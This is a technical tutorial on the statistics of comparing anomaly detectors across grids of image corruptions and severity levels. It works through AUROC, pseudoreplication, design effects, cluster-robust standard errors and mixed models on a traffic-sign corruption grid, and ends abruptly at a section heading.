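# Statistical tests and win counts for comparing anomaly detectors across many perturbation types and severity levels

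## The detectors, the perturbations and the table of results

Anomaly detection means picking out inputs that do not look like normal data, such as a circuit board with a missing part, a photograph shot through a dirty lens, or an image altered to fool a classifier. An anomaly detector gives each input a score, which is higher when the input looks less normal. Researchers who propose a new detector usually want to show that it beats an older one. Because a detector can do well on one kind of image and badly on another, they often test both on a grid of a dozen or more kinds of corruption or attack, each applied at several strengths.

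A perturbation type is one kind of corruption or attack, such as Gaussian blur. Its severity level is how strongly the experimenter applies it, often from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). One type at one level makes a condition, and the paired difference in a condition is detector A's performance minus detector B's. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) includes a grid of 60 such conditions, in which one detector leads the other by 28 percentage points in its best condition and trails by 8 in its worst. Looking at the grid is not enough to tell whether one detector reliably beats the other.

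### From scores to a performance figure

*Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) defines a detector as a function *f* that assigns a real number *f*(*x*) to every input *x*, with higher numbers for inputs more likely to be anomalies. Raw scores from different detectors can't be meaningfully compared, because one detector may return a distance in the thousands and another a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers instead compare how well each detector's scores separate anomalies from normal inputs.

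The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of anomalies a detector catches against the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lax. The area has a simpler meaning: it equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, with ties counting as half. For anomaly scores *a*₁ … *a*ₘ and normal scores *b*₁ … *b*ₙ,

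$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[a_i>b_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=b_j]\right).$$

Suppose four normal images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three anomalies score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. There are twelve pairs of one anomaly and one normal image. The anomaly at 0.9 scores higher than all four normal images, the one at 0.5 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two and ties with one, which counts as half. The total is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, so the AUROC is 9.5/12, or about 0.79. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the top anomaly scored 0.65 instead of 0.9.

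A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, describes an AUROC of 0.0 as inverted ranking. Lee and colleagues found a nearly inverted ranking when they tested a baseline that relies on the classifier's own confidence. Its AUROC against one strong attack was 5.13%, so it ranked the attacked image as more normal than the clean one in about 95 of every 100 pairs.

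Using a detector also requires choosing a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show how well the detector performs at any particular one. The false positive rate at 95% detection measures performance at one threshold. The experimenter lowers the threshold until the detector catches at least 95% of the anomalies, then calculates the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags. A lower rate is better. In the toy example, catching at least 95% of three anomalies means catching all three, so the threshold must be low enough to flag a score of 0.4. Two of the four normal images (0.4 and 0.6) are then flagged too, which gives a rate of 50%. Some papers treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their "95%" refers to normal inputs accepted, and the two versions can give different numbers for the same detector.

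Detection accuracy, the measure in the 60-condition grid, is the average of two rates: the share of anomalies flagged and the share of normal inputs passed. Chance level is therefore 50%, however many images of each kind the test contains. In the definition that Lee and colleagues give, the experimenter tries every threshold and keeps the best result:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{normal input scores}\le\delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{anomaly scores}>\delta).$$

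On the toy scores, the best threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.4. It catches every anomaly and passes half the normal images, for a detection accuracy of 75%. A threshold of 0.5 misses two of the three anomalies, which lowers the accuracy to 54%. Lee and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.5 for their own detector, while the definition uses the best threshold for each of the others. This difference should, if anything, put their detector at a disadvantage.

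### The perturbation as target and as nuisance

Papers with very similar tables can measure different things. In some experiments the perturbed image is the anomaly, and the detector should flag it because it is blurred or noisy. We can call this a target design. In others the anomaly is something else, such as a missing part, and the blur or noise makes it harder to detect. We can call this a nuisance design.

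Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, used a target design. They wanted a system that locates objects in photographs to flag images too degraded for its output to be trusted. They added a small network that maps each photograph to a point in an abstract space, and used that point's distance from the typical clean photograph as the anomaly score. They then corrupted the validation images of COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, at five severity levels and computed AUROC with clean images as normal and corrupted images as anomalies.

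*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) is an example of a nuisance design. The detectors look for products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Each test image was left unchanged, darkened at one of three strengths, or shrunk in the frame at one of three strengths. These changes don't affect whether a part is missing, but the detectors that compare a test image with stored normal data lost between 9.7 and 34.1 AUROC points. CSAD, one of the strongest of these, fell from 97.7% to 68.1%.

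Efe and Temizel computed one AUROC over the mixture of seven conditions, which is stricter than averaging seven separate ones. The single AUROC also compares darkened normal images with undarkened anomalies, so a detector that gives every dark image a higher score gets a lower AUROC even if it ranks the images within each condition perfectly. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, also studied nuisances. They applied four corruptions, each at severity 5, to photographs of factory products and kept the real defects as the anomalies to find.

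Higher severity generally makes detection easier in the design where the corruption is the target, and harder in the design where it is a nuisance. In the 60-condition grid, where the corruption is the target, the older detector's accuracy rises from 70.39% on mild haze to 100% at level 3. A claim that detector A is "better at high severity" therefore refers to easy cases in the first design and hard cases in the second.

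The correct answer for a given image can also differ between papers. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) presents a detector for deliberate attacks and counts it as a success when the detector does not flag ordinary Gaussian noise. Lee and colleagues count Gaussian noise as an anomaly, so a detector that does very well on one of these tests could fail the other.

A detector can score well in a target design even when the underlying classifier copes badly with corruption. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), a model's uncertainty score separated altered images of handwritten digits from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.934, but the model classified the altered digits poorly. The target can also be the classifier's mistakes, as in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026). In that case, corruption changes how common the target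 is. The classifier was wrong on 24.7% of images with mild brightness changes and on 93.0% of images with severe impulse noise.

### The grids

Most corruption grids are based on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to test classifiers. They built it from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, using 15 corruption types at five levels, or 75 conditions. The types fall into four families: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Others then used the images to test detectors. For example, O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov (2024), in *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*,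 checked whether corruption disturbs the statistical regularities of natural images. They caution that their method may detect changes in the image itself but not a new kind of object.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), one per family, so that researchers could tune their models without touching the 15 test types. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) kept that separation in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, which applied the grid to systems that locate objects. On CIFAR-10-C, the version made from CIFAR-10's small images, researchers often pool all 19 types. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) does this, which gives 19 × 5 = 95 test sets, each a corrupted copy of the same 10,000 images. Four of the 19 types are noise and five are blur, so the grid holds fewer distinct kinds of damage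 than its size suggests. The types also overlap slightly, because ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise has some JPEG compression too.

A severity level is a rank within one perturbation type, so the same level can differ in difficulty from one type to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, because fog tends to hide an object more than a brightness change does. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) introduces six new corruptions, with the five levels of each tuned on two standard measures of image similarity, using the ImageNet-C levels as the reference. At level 5, the new corruptions were still often harsher than those in ImageNet-C.

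Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built *CURE-TSR* from images of 14 kinds of traffic sign, cropped from street video and from a simulator. They used visual-effects software to simulate 12 challenging conditions: loss of colour, lens blur, codec errors (which shift or scramble parts of the picture), darkening, dirty lens, overexposure, Gaussian blur, noise, rain, shadow, snow and haze. Each condition has five severity levels, which makes 60 combinations. The real-world test set holds 3,334 images per combination, 200,040 in all. The real images in the training and test sets come from only 49 video sequences.

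The steps between levels are uneven here too. For the dirty lens, Temel and colleagues overlaid more dirt at each level, but the new dirt does not always land on the sign, so a higher level can leave the sign as readable as before. Codec errors cut the accuracy of every classifier they tested by at least 30% even at level 1. Haze combines smoothing, exposure, brightness and contrast effects, so it is related to both blur and overexposure.

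Studies usually list adversarial attacks without grading them by severity. An adversarial attack is a change to an image, often too small to see, that an algorithm computes to make a classifier err. Lee and colleagues ran seven on CIFAR-10 images: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), Carlini and Wagner's attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative least-likely class method, a semantic attack and AutoAttack. They ran each at a single setting, and capped the change at 0.03 for FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses five attacks, and also tests the detector on the other four after training it only on PGD images.

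An experimenter could build a severity ladder by raising the cap in steps, and *RAID* includes several caps. But the cap alone doesn't determine how much harm a change does. In that benchmark, random noise under the same cap cut AUROC by 9.8 to 15.9% of its clean value, while the computed attack cut it by 64.8 to 86.8%.

### Purview against Mahalanobis, 60 conditions

Purview, the detector by Lee and colleagues, estimates how much a trained image classifier would have to change to accommodate a new image, on the assumption that unfamiliar images require larger changes. It pairs the image with an artificial label that marks every class as correct and computes the loss, a number for how far the classifier's output is from that label. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which indicates how strongly each of the classifier's parameters would need to shift to reduce the loss. A small two-layer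 network takes the squared length of the gradient for each set of parameters and produces a score between 0 and 1. This network is trained on both clean and anomalous examples, so Purview, unlike many anomaly detectors, uses anomalies in training.

The competing detector dates from 2018 and uses the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far the classifier's internal activations for an image lie from those typical of the training classes, adjusted for how widely the activations normally spread in each direction. Lee and colleagues chose it for comparison because it had done best among the older methods in their earlier experiments.

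The comparison follows the target design, in which clean test images are normal and their corrupted versions are anomalies. Each result is an average over ten rounds, from five-fold cross-validation repeated with a second random seed. The researchers report detection accuracy because AUROC was close to its ceiling for both detectors in many conditions, and because their significance test uses the detectors' predictions.

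On CIFAR-10-C, Purview scores higher in all 95 conditions and never drops below 98%. The CURE-TSR results are less one-sided, so they are more useful for studying how to read a grid. The table below gives Purview's detection accuracy minus the Mahalanobis detector's, in percentage points, computed from the accuracies that Lee and colleagues published. For rain at level 1, for example, the difference is 93.83 − 74.81 = +19.02. The study dates from 2023, so the numbers don't show how good detectors are now.

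| Perturbation type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decolorization | −3.52 | +3.55 | +13.55 | +9.07 | +9.46 |
| Lens blur | +7.73 | +11.67 | +2.91 | +0.29 | −1.65 |
| Codec error | +15.92 | +15.63 | +23.68 | +27.41 | +28.20 |
| Darkening | +11.91 | +22.30 | +1.25 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Dirty lens | −2.92 | +5.80 | +17.19 | +15.95 | −0.80 |
| Exposure | +9.49 | −8.16 | −3.63 | −2.10 | −0.49 |
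| Gaussian blur | +13.47 | +7.32 | −0.85 | +7.21 | −2.65 |
| Noise | −3.45 | −2.56 | +14.57 | +19.82 | +12.04 |
| Rain | +19.02 | +6.43 | +3.20 | +1.82 | +1.12 |
| Shadow | −5.89 | +4.69 | +11.37 | +17.65 | +8.77 |
| Snow | +4.80 | +7.79 | +0.70 | −6.61 | −7.56 |
| Haze | +19.16 | +0.98 | −0.82 | −1.59 | −1.21 |

A small gap between the detectors can mean that both do well or that both do badly. Under darkening at level 4 the gap is −0.07 because both detectors are almost perfect (99.93% and 100%), which leaves little room for a difference. Under a dirty lens at level 1 the gap is −2.92, and both accuracies (50.45% and 53.37%) are close to the 50% expected from chance. The large gaps for codec errors come mostly from the Mahalanobis detector's low accuracy, which stays between 55% and 59% at every level while Purview's climbs from 72% to 84%.

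### Four statistical terms

Lee and colleagues tested every condition for statistical significance and report that Purview won 94.7% of the conditions with significant results across the two datasets. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what a significance test can and cannot establish.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no difference. For one condition, it would usually be that both detectors have the same true accuracy, which is the accuracy they would have on an unlimited supply of images from that condition. A test either rejects this assumption or fails to reject it, and failing to reject it does not show that the detectors are equally accurate.

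The p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p value falls below a limit fixed in advance, which Lee and colleagues set at 0.05.

A confidence interval is a range of true differences compatible with the data. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, provided the method's assumptions hold. The +3.20 for rain at level 3 would be convincing with an interval from +2.8 to +3.6, but much less convincing with one from −4 to +10.

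Statistical power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a real difference of a given size exists. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of independent observations, and falls as the measurements get noisier. A test with 30% power misses a difference of that size seven times out of ten.

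## Decide what the claim covers and what counts as one observation

"Purview beats the Mahalanobis detector" can mean that Purview does better on the 60 conditions in the traffic-sign grid, or that it does better on corruptions of this kind, including ones outside the grid. The 60 differences support the narrower claim more firmly, so researchers should decide which claim they are making before they calculate any uncertainty.

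### Fixed conditions and sampled conditions

Under the narrow claim, anyone repeating the experiment would use the same 12 perturbation types at the same five levels, and only the test images and training runs would change. Purview's lead averages 22.2 points on codec errors and is slightly negative on snow, but this difference adds no uncertainty to the average lead because every repeat would include both types. Under the broad claim, the 12 types are a sample from a larger collection. A repeat would draw 12 others, perhaps with more types like snow, and the average lead would change as a result.

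Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make the same distinction for tests of language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. A summary of this work by NIST, the US standards institute, titled *New Report*, shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Many evaluators divide the standard deviation across questions by the square root of the number of questions, which gives needlessly wide intervals if the claim is only about that benchmark.

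For the narrow claim about a grid of *C* conditions, the variance of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{c'=1}^{C}\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon_c,\varepsilon_{c'}),$$

where *ε*ₛ, for a condition *s*, is the error that comes from using a limited number of images and training runs. The spread between conditions does not appear in it. Lee and colleagues print each accuracy and mark the significant differences, but their table has no standard errors, so nobody can work out this variance from it. (A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a result over repeated experiments.) The broad claim needs only the differences themselves, because the spread between types supplies the uncertainty.

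That makes the number of types the main limit on the evidence. For example, *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compares ten models that classify recordings of brain activity, using accuracies already averaged over repeated training runs. When the researchers kept only five of the 22 tasks, a median of 2 of the 45 model pairs differed significantly, compared with 15 pairs when they used all 22. More training runs on the same five tasks would have made each accuracy more precise, but would not have shown how the models perform on other tasks.

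Treating perturbation types as a sample is an idealisation. Temel and colleagues chose 12 types that visual-effects software could simulate, rather than drawing them at random from everything that can go wrong with a photograph of a traffic sign. The broad claim is best read as covering other types that the same designers might just as well have included, at similar strengths. It does not cover adversarial attacks. A still broader claim, about image collections in general, would rest on two datasets, however many conditions each contains.

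### What the conditions have in common

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for engineering and computing students, describes a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports *n* = 1,000,000. All the packets passed through one simulated network with one random seed, so the researcher has observed one experimental unit a million times. Counting related measurements as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication. To avoid it, Krishnamachari recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws new conditions and counting units at that level.

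By that standard, the 60 conditions amount to far fewer than 60 observations of how the detectors handle corruption. The five levels of each type are versions of the same operation, and their results are similar. Across the 12 types, Purview's leads at levels 4 and 5 have a correlation of 0.84. On codec errors, for example, Purview leads by 27.41 points at level 4, so its 28.20-point lead at level 5 is unsurprising.

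Every condition also reuses the same clean test images, so a sign that is unusually hard to judge can affect all 60 results. Some perturbation types overlap as well. For example, lens blur and Gaussian blur both smooth the picture, and Purview's average leads on them are similar (4.2 and 4.9 points).

The hardest dependence to deal with comes from the classifier. Lee and colleagues trained a single ResNet for the whole traffic-sign grid, and both detectors rely on it. Suppose the network's random starting values happened to give Purview an extra two points over the other detector in every comparison. All 60 differences would rise by two, their spread would stay the same, and no calculation on the table could separate this luck from a real advantage. Measuring this error requires training several classifiers and repeating the grid with each.

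*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) shows how pseudoreplication can affect a p value. The study compared two sizes of a penalty that helps decide which saved version of a classifier to keep, under each of two scoring rules. It covered nine combinations of dataset and training regime (such as less data or noisy labels), with five training runs each. Applying two selection methods to the same runs gave 9 × 5 × 2 = 90 pairs. With these pairs treated as independent, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test based on ranks, gave p = 0.017 for both scoring rules.

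Ahmadian then averaged the ten differences in each combination and tested the eight originally planned combinations. The p values became 0.50 and 0.125, or 0.625 and 0.219 with the ninth combination included. The average differences barely changed, so nearly all of the apparent evidence had come from counting each difference as a separate observation. Ahmadian points out that even eight overstates the number of independent observations, because the eight combinations use only two datasets.

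However, the larger p values do not show that the penalties are equally good. Five of the eight combinations were exact ties under one scoring rule, and three were under the other. With so few non-zero differences left, the smallest p values the test could have produced were 0.25 and 0.0625, even if all the differences had the same sign.

### The design effect

The design effect measures how much relatedness inflates the variance of an average. Take *m* values, each with variance *σ*², and let every pair have correlation *ρ* (rho). The variance of their sum consists of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρσ*². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average:

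$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 when the values are unrelated and *m* when they are copies of each other. In *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to Kish's work on survey sampling. Economists use a closely related formula called the Moulton factor. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that even a tiny correlation can greatly increase the variance when groups are large. With 100 values per group, a correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance by almost six.

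An example in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) has 20 tasks with 100 runs each, and every task's true success rate is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Averaging by task and pooling all 2,000 runs give the same overall success rate but different standard errors. Two runs of the same task have a correlation of 1/3 here, so the formula gives a design effect of 1 + 99/3 = 34. Pooling would typically give a standard error of about 0.011, but the correct figure is about 0.065.

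On the traffic-sign grid, *m* is 5 and the correlation has to come from the data. A standard estimate compares the variation between blocks (a block being all five levels of one type) with the variation inside them. Let MSB be five times the variance of the 12 block averages, and MSW the average variance within a block. Then

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\text{MSB}-\text{MSW}}{\text{MSB}+(m-1)\,\text{MSW}}=\frac{167.0-62.4}{167.0+4\times 62.4}\approx 0.25.$$

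The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.0, so the 60 conditions provide about as much information about the average lead as 30 independent ones. Treating all 60 as independent gives a standard error of 1.17 points, and multiplying by the square root of 2 raises it to about 1.65.

Twelve blocks are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the differences were normally distributed, the 95% interval would be about 0.03 to 0.59 for the correlation and 1.1 to 3.3 for the design effect. The estimate also depends heavily on codec errors, where Purview leads by a wide margin at every level. Without codec errors, the estimated correlation is −0.06.

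The levels of the other 11 types are still related. Among those types, the correlation is 0.76 between the leads at levels 4 and 5, but −0.59 between the leads at levels 1 and 5. Purview tends to lead at one end of the scale and lose its lead at the other, as it does on haze, so the positive and negative correlations cancel. A formula with a single *ρ* cannot describe that pattern.

Whether to group observations depends on how the study sampled its units and assigned its treatments, and a correlation in the results does not settle it. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and others that argues against going back to counting single conditions when the estimated correlation is near zero. A new perturbation type would add all five of its levels to the grid at once, so for the broad claim the type is the unit whatever value *ρ* takes.

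### Average within each block

The simplest remedy is to replace the five differences in each block with their average and analyse the 12 averages. If *d̄*ₜ is the average for type *t*, *T* is the number of types and *s* is the standard deviation of the *T* averages, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d\pm t_{T-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}=6.30\pm 2.201\times\frac{5.78}{\sqrt{12}},$$

or 2.6 to 10.0 points. The multiplier 2.201 comes from the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which allows for having estimated *s* from only 12 numbers. The table sets this interval beside three alternatives.

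| Treatment of the grid | Units | Average lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every condition independent | 60 | 6.30 | 1.17 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| One average per type | 12 | 6.30 | 1.67 | 2.6 to 10.0 |
| The two blurs merged into one type | 11 | 6.46 | 1.82 | 2.4 to 10.5 |
| Codec errors left out | 11 | 4.86 | 0.92 | 2.8 to 6.9 |

Purview's average lead remains statistically significant however the observations are counted. Dividing the average by its standard error gives a t statistic of 5.4 when all conditions count separately (59 degrees of freedom) and 3.8 when each type counts once (11 degrees of freedom). The p value rises from about one in a million to about 0.003, so the evidence looks much weaker, but the direction of the result doesn't change. A smaller average lead could have lost significance when each type counted once.

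The interval estimates the average lead over many types, not the lead on any one new type. A 95% prediction interval for the average lead on a single new type is 6.30 ± 13.2, or roughly −7 to 20 points. This range is approximate because codec errors make the distribution lopsided, but it fits the table, where two of the 12 types (exposure and snow) have negative averages. One can defend the claim that Purview leads on average over corruptions of this kind, but not that it will lead on the next corruption.

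Researchers in other fields use the same remedy. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports three runs of each agent on 93 or 100 programming tasks. The analysis averages the three runs, then takes one paired difference per task and divides the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of tasks.

The data in *Please Reach Out* are structured more like a corruption grid. Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) wrote messages that each disclose one of 42 symptoms of depression or anxiety, with every symptom at four severity levels and in five wordings, and measured how often language models recommended professional help. To test whether earlier conversation changed that rate, they averaged the results for all messages about each symptom and ran paired t-tests on the 42 averages. They call this conservative because it "assumes a correlation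 of 1.0" between messages about the same symptom.

That criticism is too harsh, because averaging doesn't assume any particular correlation. If the messages about a symptom were unrelated, their averages would vary less from symptom to symptom, and the standard error would be correspondingly smaller. In a balanced design, the drawback is fewer degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier on the traffic-sign grid from 2.00 to 2.20.

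Averaging works less well when there are very few blocks or one is extreme, because the t interval relies on the block averages being roughly normal. It also gives each block equal weight, so a perturbation type tested at one severity level counts as much as a type tested at five. Averaging discards the pattern across severity levels, which may be what the reader most wants to know.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

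A cluster-robust standard error keeps all the individual differences but lets those in the same group have any pattern of correlation. It adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so deviations that point the same way reinforce each other. For an average of *N* differences in *G* groups, the most common version is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in g}(d_{gi}-\bar d)\Bigr)^{2}}.$$

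On the traffic-sign grid this gives 1.67, the same figure as the block averages, because every type has five levels. The method is more useful when types have different numbers of levels or when the researcher fits a regression that includes severity.

It is less reliable when there are few groups. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the standard errors then tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, and that tests reject true null hypotheses too often. Drawing on Cameron and Miller, Didenko and colleagues give about 50 groups as the usual minimum. They put the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8 to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. A typical corruption grid has 12 to 19 types, which is within that range.

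Dropping the factor *G*/(*G* − 1) lowers the standard error on this grid from 1.67 to 1.60, and using the normal multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.20 narrows the interval further. For a plain average over a balanced grid, keeping the factor and using the t distribution largely removes the bias. In regressions with uneven groups, the bias can remain, and MacKinnon and colleagues recommend adding a wild cluster bootstrap. In its simplest form, this builds artificial datasets in which the null hypothesis holds, each time flipping the sign of every residual in a randomly chosen set of groups.

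They also advise recalculating the result with each group left out in turn, to find groups with unusual influence. Leaving out codec errors lowers Purview's average lead from 6.30 to 4.86 points, while leaving out any other single type keeps it between 6.1 and 7.0. A paper that reports the 6.30-point lead should mention that almost a quarter of it depends on codec errors.

The researcher must also decide how broad the groups should be. Groups that are too narrow cause false positives by treating related results as independent, but overly broad ones leave few units and reduce power. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss one rule of thumb, which is to choose the grouping with the largest standard error. On this grid, that favours merging the two blurs, though the interval changes little. Haze is harder to place because it is related to both blurs and to overexposure, and grouping it with all three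 would put four of the 12 types in one group.

### Resample whole blocks

To estimate uncertainty, the block bootstrap draws 12 types at random from the original 12, with repeats allowed, and keeps all five levels of each drawn type together as a block. It calculates the average difference across the resulting grid, does this perhaps 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing 60 conditions individually would break up the blocks and again assume that the conditions are independent.

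The resampling scheme should match the claim. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, compares two schemes for programming tasks grouped by software repository. One resamples tasks within each repository, which keeps the mix of repositories fixed. The other gives all tasks from a repository the same random weight, which allows for effects they share. One benchmark in the study has 12 repositories and another has three task categories. The theory behind the second scheme does not guarantee accurate results with so few groups, so the study treats that scheme as a stress test.

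For the narrow claim about a corruption grid, the analyst should keep all 60 conditions and resample the source images, keeping each image's clean and corrupted versions together to preserve the dependence between conditions. This requires the score for every image, which published tables rarely include.

The bootstrap is less reliable with only 12 blocks to resample. About 35% of the resampled grids would contain no codec errors, and others would contain them several times. Even with unlimited resamples, the standard error is 1.60, the same underestimate that comes from dropping *G*/(*G* − 1), and the simple percentile interval has no t multiplier to compensate. Ahmadian had the same problem with eight units. For one scoring rule, the bootstrap interval for the difference was −0.0071 to −0.0005, which excludes zero, while the t interval was −0.0078 to 0.0011, which includes it. Ahmadian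 took the disagreement as a sign that the bootstrap was unstable and relied on the t interval. More resamples would not have helped, since they would all reuse the same eight numbers.

### Fit a mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model describes the sources of variation explicitly. For the difference *d*ₜₗ on perturbation type *t* at severity level *l*, the simplest version is

$$d_{tl}=\mu+u_t+e_{tl},\qquad u_t\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad e_{tl}\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

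Here *μ* is the average lead over the population of types, *uₜ* is how far type *t* departs from that average, and *e*ₜₗ is the remainder at level *l*. The correlation between two levels of one type is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), where *τ* is the standard deviation between types and *σ* is the standard deviation of the remainder. On the traffic-sign grid, the estimates are 4.6 points for *τ* and 7.9 points for *σ*, which give a correlation of 0.25, as before.

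The model's formula for the standard error helps with planning. With *T* types and *L* levels of each,

$$\text{SE}(\hat\mu)=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2}{TL}}.$$

With 12 types and five levels this is again 1.67. Doubling the levels to ten would lower it to about 1.50, and even an unlimited number of levels would leave it at 1.32. Doubling the types to 24, with five levels each, would lower it to 1.18. Both ways of doubling produce 120 conditions, so a researcher who can run 120 is better off adding types than levels.

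*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies a larger statistical model of this kind to leaderboards of AI agents, with separate terms for benchmarks, tasks, models and the software around the models. It finds that a benchmark with many observations may still provide little evidence about which model is better if the differences between tasks are much larger than the differences between models. The analysis also shows that variation is hard to estimate from few groups. The standard deviation for how models' results shift from task to task is 0.88, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01, based on 18,856 combinations of task and model. For shifts from benchmark to benchmark, based on 182 combinations, it is 0.52, with a wider interval of 0.12 to 0.80.

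The simple model fits the traffic-sign grid poorly in one respect: it gives every pair of levels the same correlation. A better version lets the lead rise or fall with severity, at a different rate for each type:

$$d_{tl}=\mu+\beta\,(l-3)+u_t+b_t\,(l-3)+e_{tl}.$$

The slope *β* is the average change in Purview's lead per level, and *bₜ* is how far type *t*'s slope departs from *β*. Because the grid is balanced and level 3 is the midpoint, *μ* and its standard error stay at 6.30 and 1.67. The model now describes the trend across levels, but it has to use 12 types to estimate how much the slopes vary. It also assumes that the trends are straight lines, and those for dirty lens and Gaussian blur clearly are not.

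If a researcher leaves out codec errors and fits the simple model, the estimated variance between types is zero, and the model treats the remaining 55 conditions as independent. The estimate is zero because opposite trends across severity cancel, so it doesn't prove that the types are interchangeable. Accuracies near 100% also shrink the differences towards zero at some severity levels, which violates the assumption of equal variance.

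A generalized linear mixed model avoids part of that problem by working with individual right and wrong answers on the log-odds scale. With image-level results, it can also include a term for each source image to account for images that recur in every condition. NIST reports that, in tests of 22 language models, mixed models of this kind gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, though they require extra assumptions. For a table of 60 differences from 12 types, the block averages need fewer assumptions and give the same standard error.

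## Make the comparison fair before testing it

A significance test shows whether a measured difference is larger than chance would usually produce. It doesn't show where the difference comes from. If the experiment gives one detector an unfair advantage, its observed average lead is

$$\bar d=\Delta+b+\varepsilon,$$

where *Δ* is the true lead, *b* is the unfair advantage and *ε* is chance error. A larger experiment shrinks *ε* but leaves *b* as it was. Suppose the detectors are equally good and *b* is 2 points. With 12 perturbation types that vary as much as those in the traffic-sign grid, the t statistic would typically be about 1.2, which is not significant. With 100 such types it would be about 3.5, for a p value below 0.001. The larger study would give much stronger evidence for a lead that does not exist.

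In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) reversed a result without retraining anything. They compared detectors that look for unusual members of a network, such as fraudulent accounts, and trained each detector ten times. On one dataset, they first scored each run at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best test result. Their own detector, OUTPOST, led its rival NSReg by 1.4 AUROC points and was ahead in nine of the ten runs (p = 0.014). They then picked the epoch using separate validation data, as a user would have to. OUTPOST trailed by 1.4 points and was ahead in only two runs (p = 0.065).

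### Choosing checkpoints with the test labels

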